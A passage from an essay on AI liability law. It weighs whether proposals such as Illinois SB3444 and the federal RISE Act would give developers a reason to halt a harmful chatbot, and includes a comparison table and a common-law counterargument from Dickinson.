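Other proposals would reduce liability for companies that publish safety information. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

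SB3444 could encourage a halt in one situation. Suppose all the harm in the worked example counted as critical harm, and a court would consider it reckless to continue after the warning but not to have launched the chatbot. The company would then owe nothing for past harm but would face $60 million in expected claims for future harm if it continued, so it would halt. Like Ben-Shahar's idea of barring claims over earlier sales, this would leave past victims without compensation. However, the company would halt only if it thought a finding of recklessness was more than two-thirds likely, because otherwise the expected claims would be smaller than its $40 million profit.

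The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires only an "illustrative summary" of the actions a developer "may take" at each risk threshold, so the safety protocol itself wouldn't make the company stop. A legislature could make the liability protection much more useful by requiring the developer to name the steps it *will* take, and removing the protection if it doesn't take them.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act proposes a similar exchange at the federal level. Developers would get protection from some lawsuits if they disclosed details such as how they had trained and tested their models. VentureBeat reports that the bill would have applied to conduct after 1 December 2025. The bill would reward a company for describing its model's weaknesses, which might help customers avoid them, but the company could disclose a danger and still keep the model running.

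| Law or proposal | Status | Effect on the decision to halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | No reward for halting, but courts could order changes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Liability gives no reward for halting, but the government could order a halt |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | No specific reward or penalty |
| California's bar on the autonomy defence | In force | No specific reward or penalty |
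| Illinois SB3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | Punishes delay only if it is reckless |
| RISE Act | Introduced in the Senate | Rewards disclosure, whether or not the company halts |

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rather leave AI to the general rules that judges have developed over centuries. He argues that laws written for one technology soon become outdated, and that large companies shape them to their own advantage. OpenAI's support for SB3444 and Anthropic's draft bill lend some support to his second argument. Judges could also make some of the legal changes, by holding that a hosted system is supplied again with each use. But they can't set up an agency, and they are unlikely to reduce one victim's damages to encourage a company to protect somebody else.
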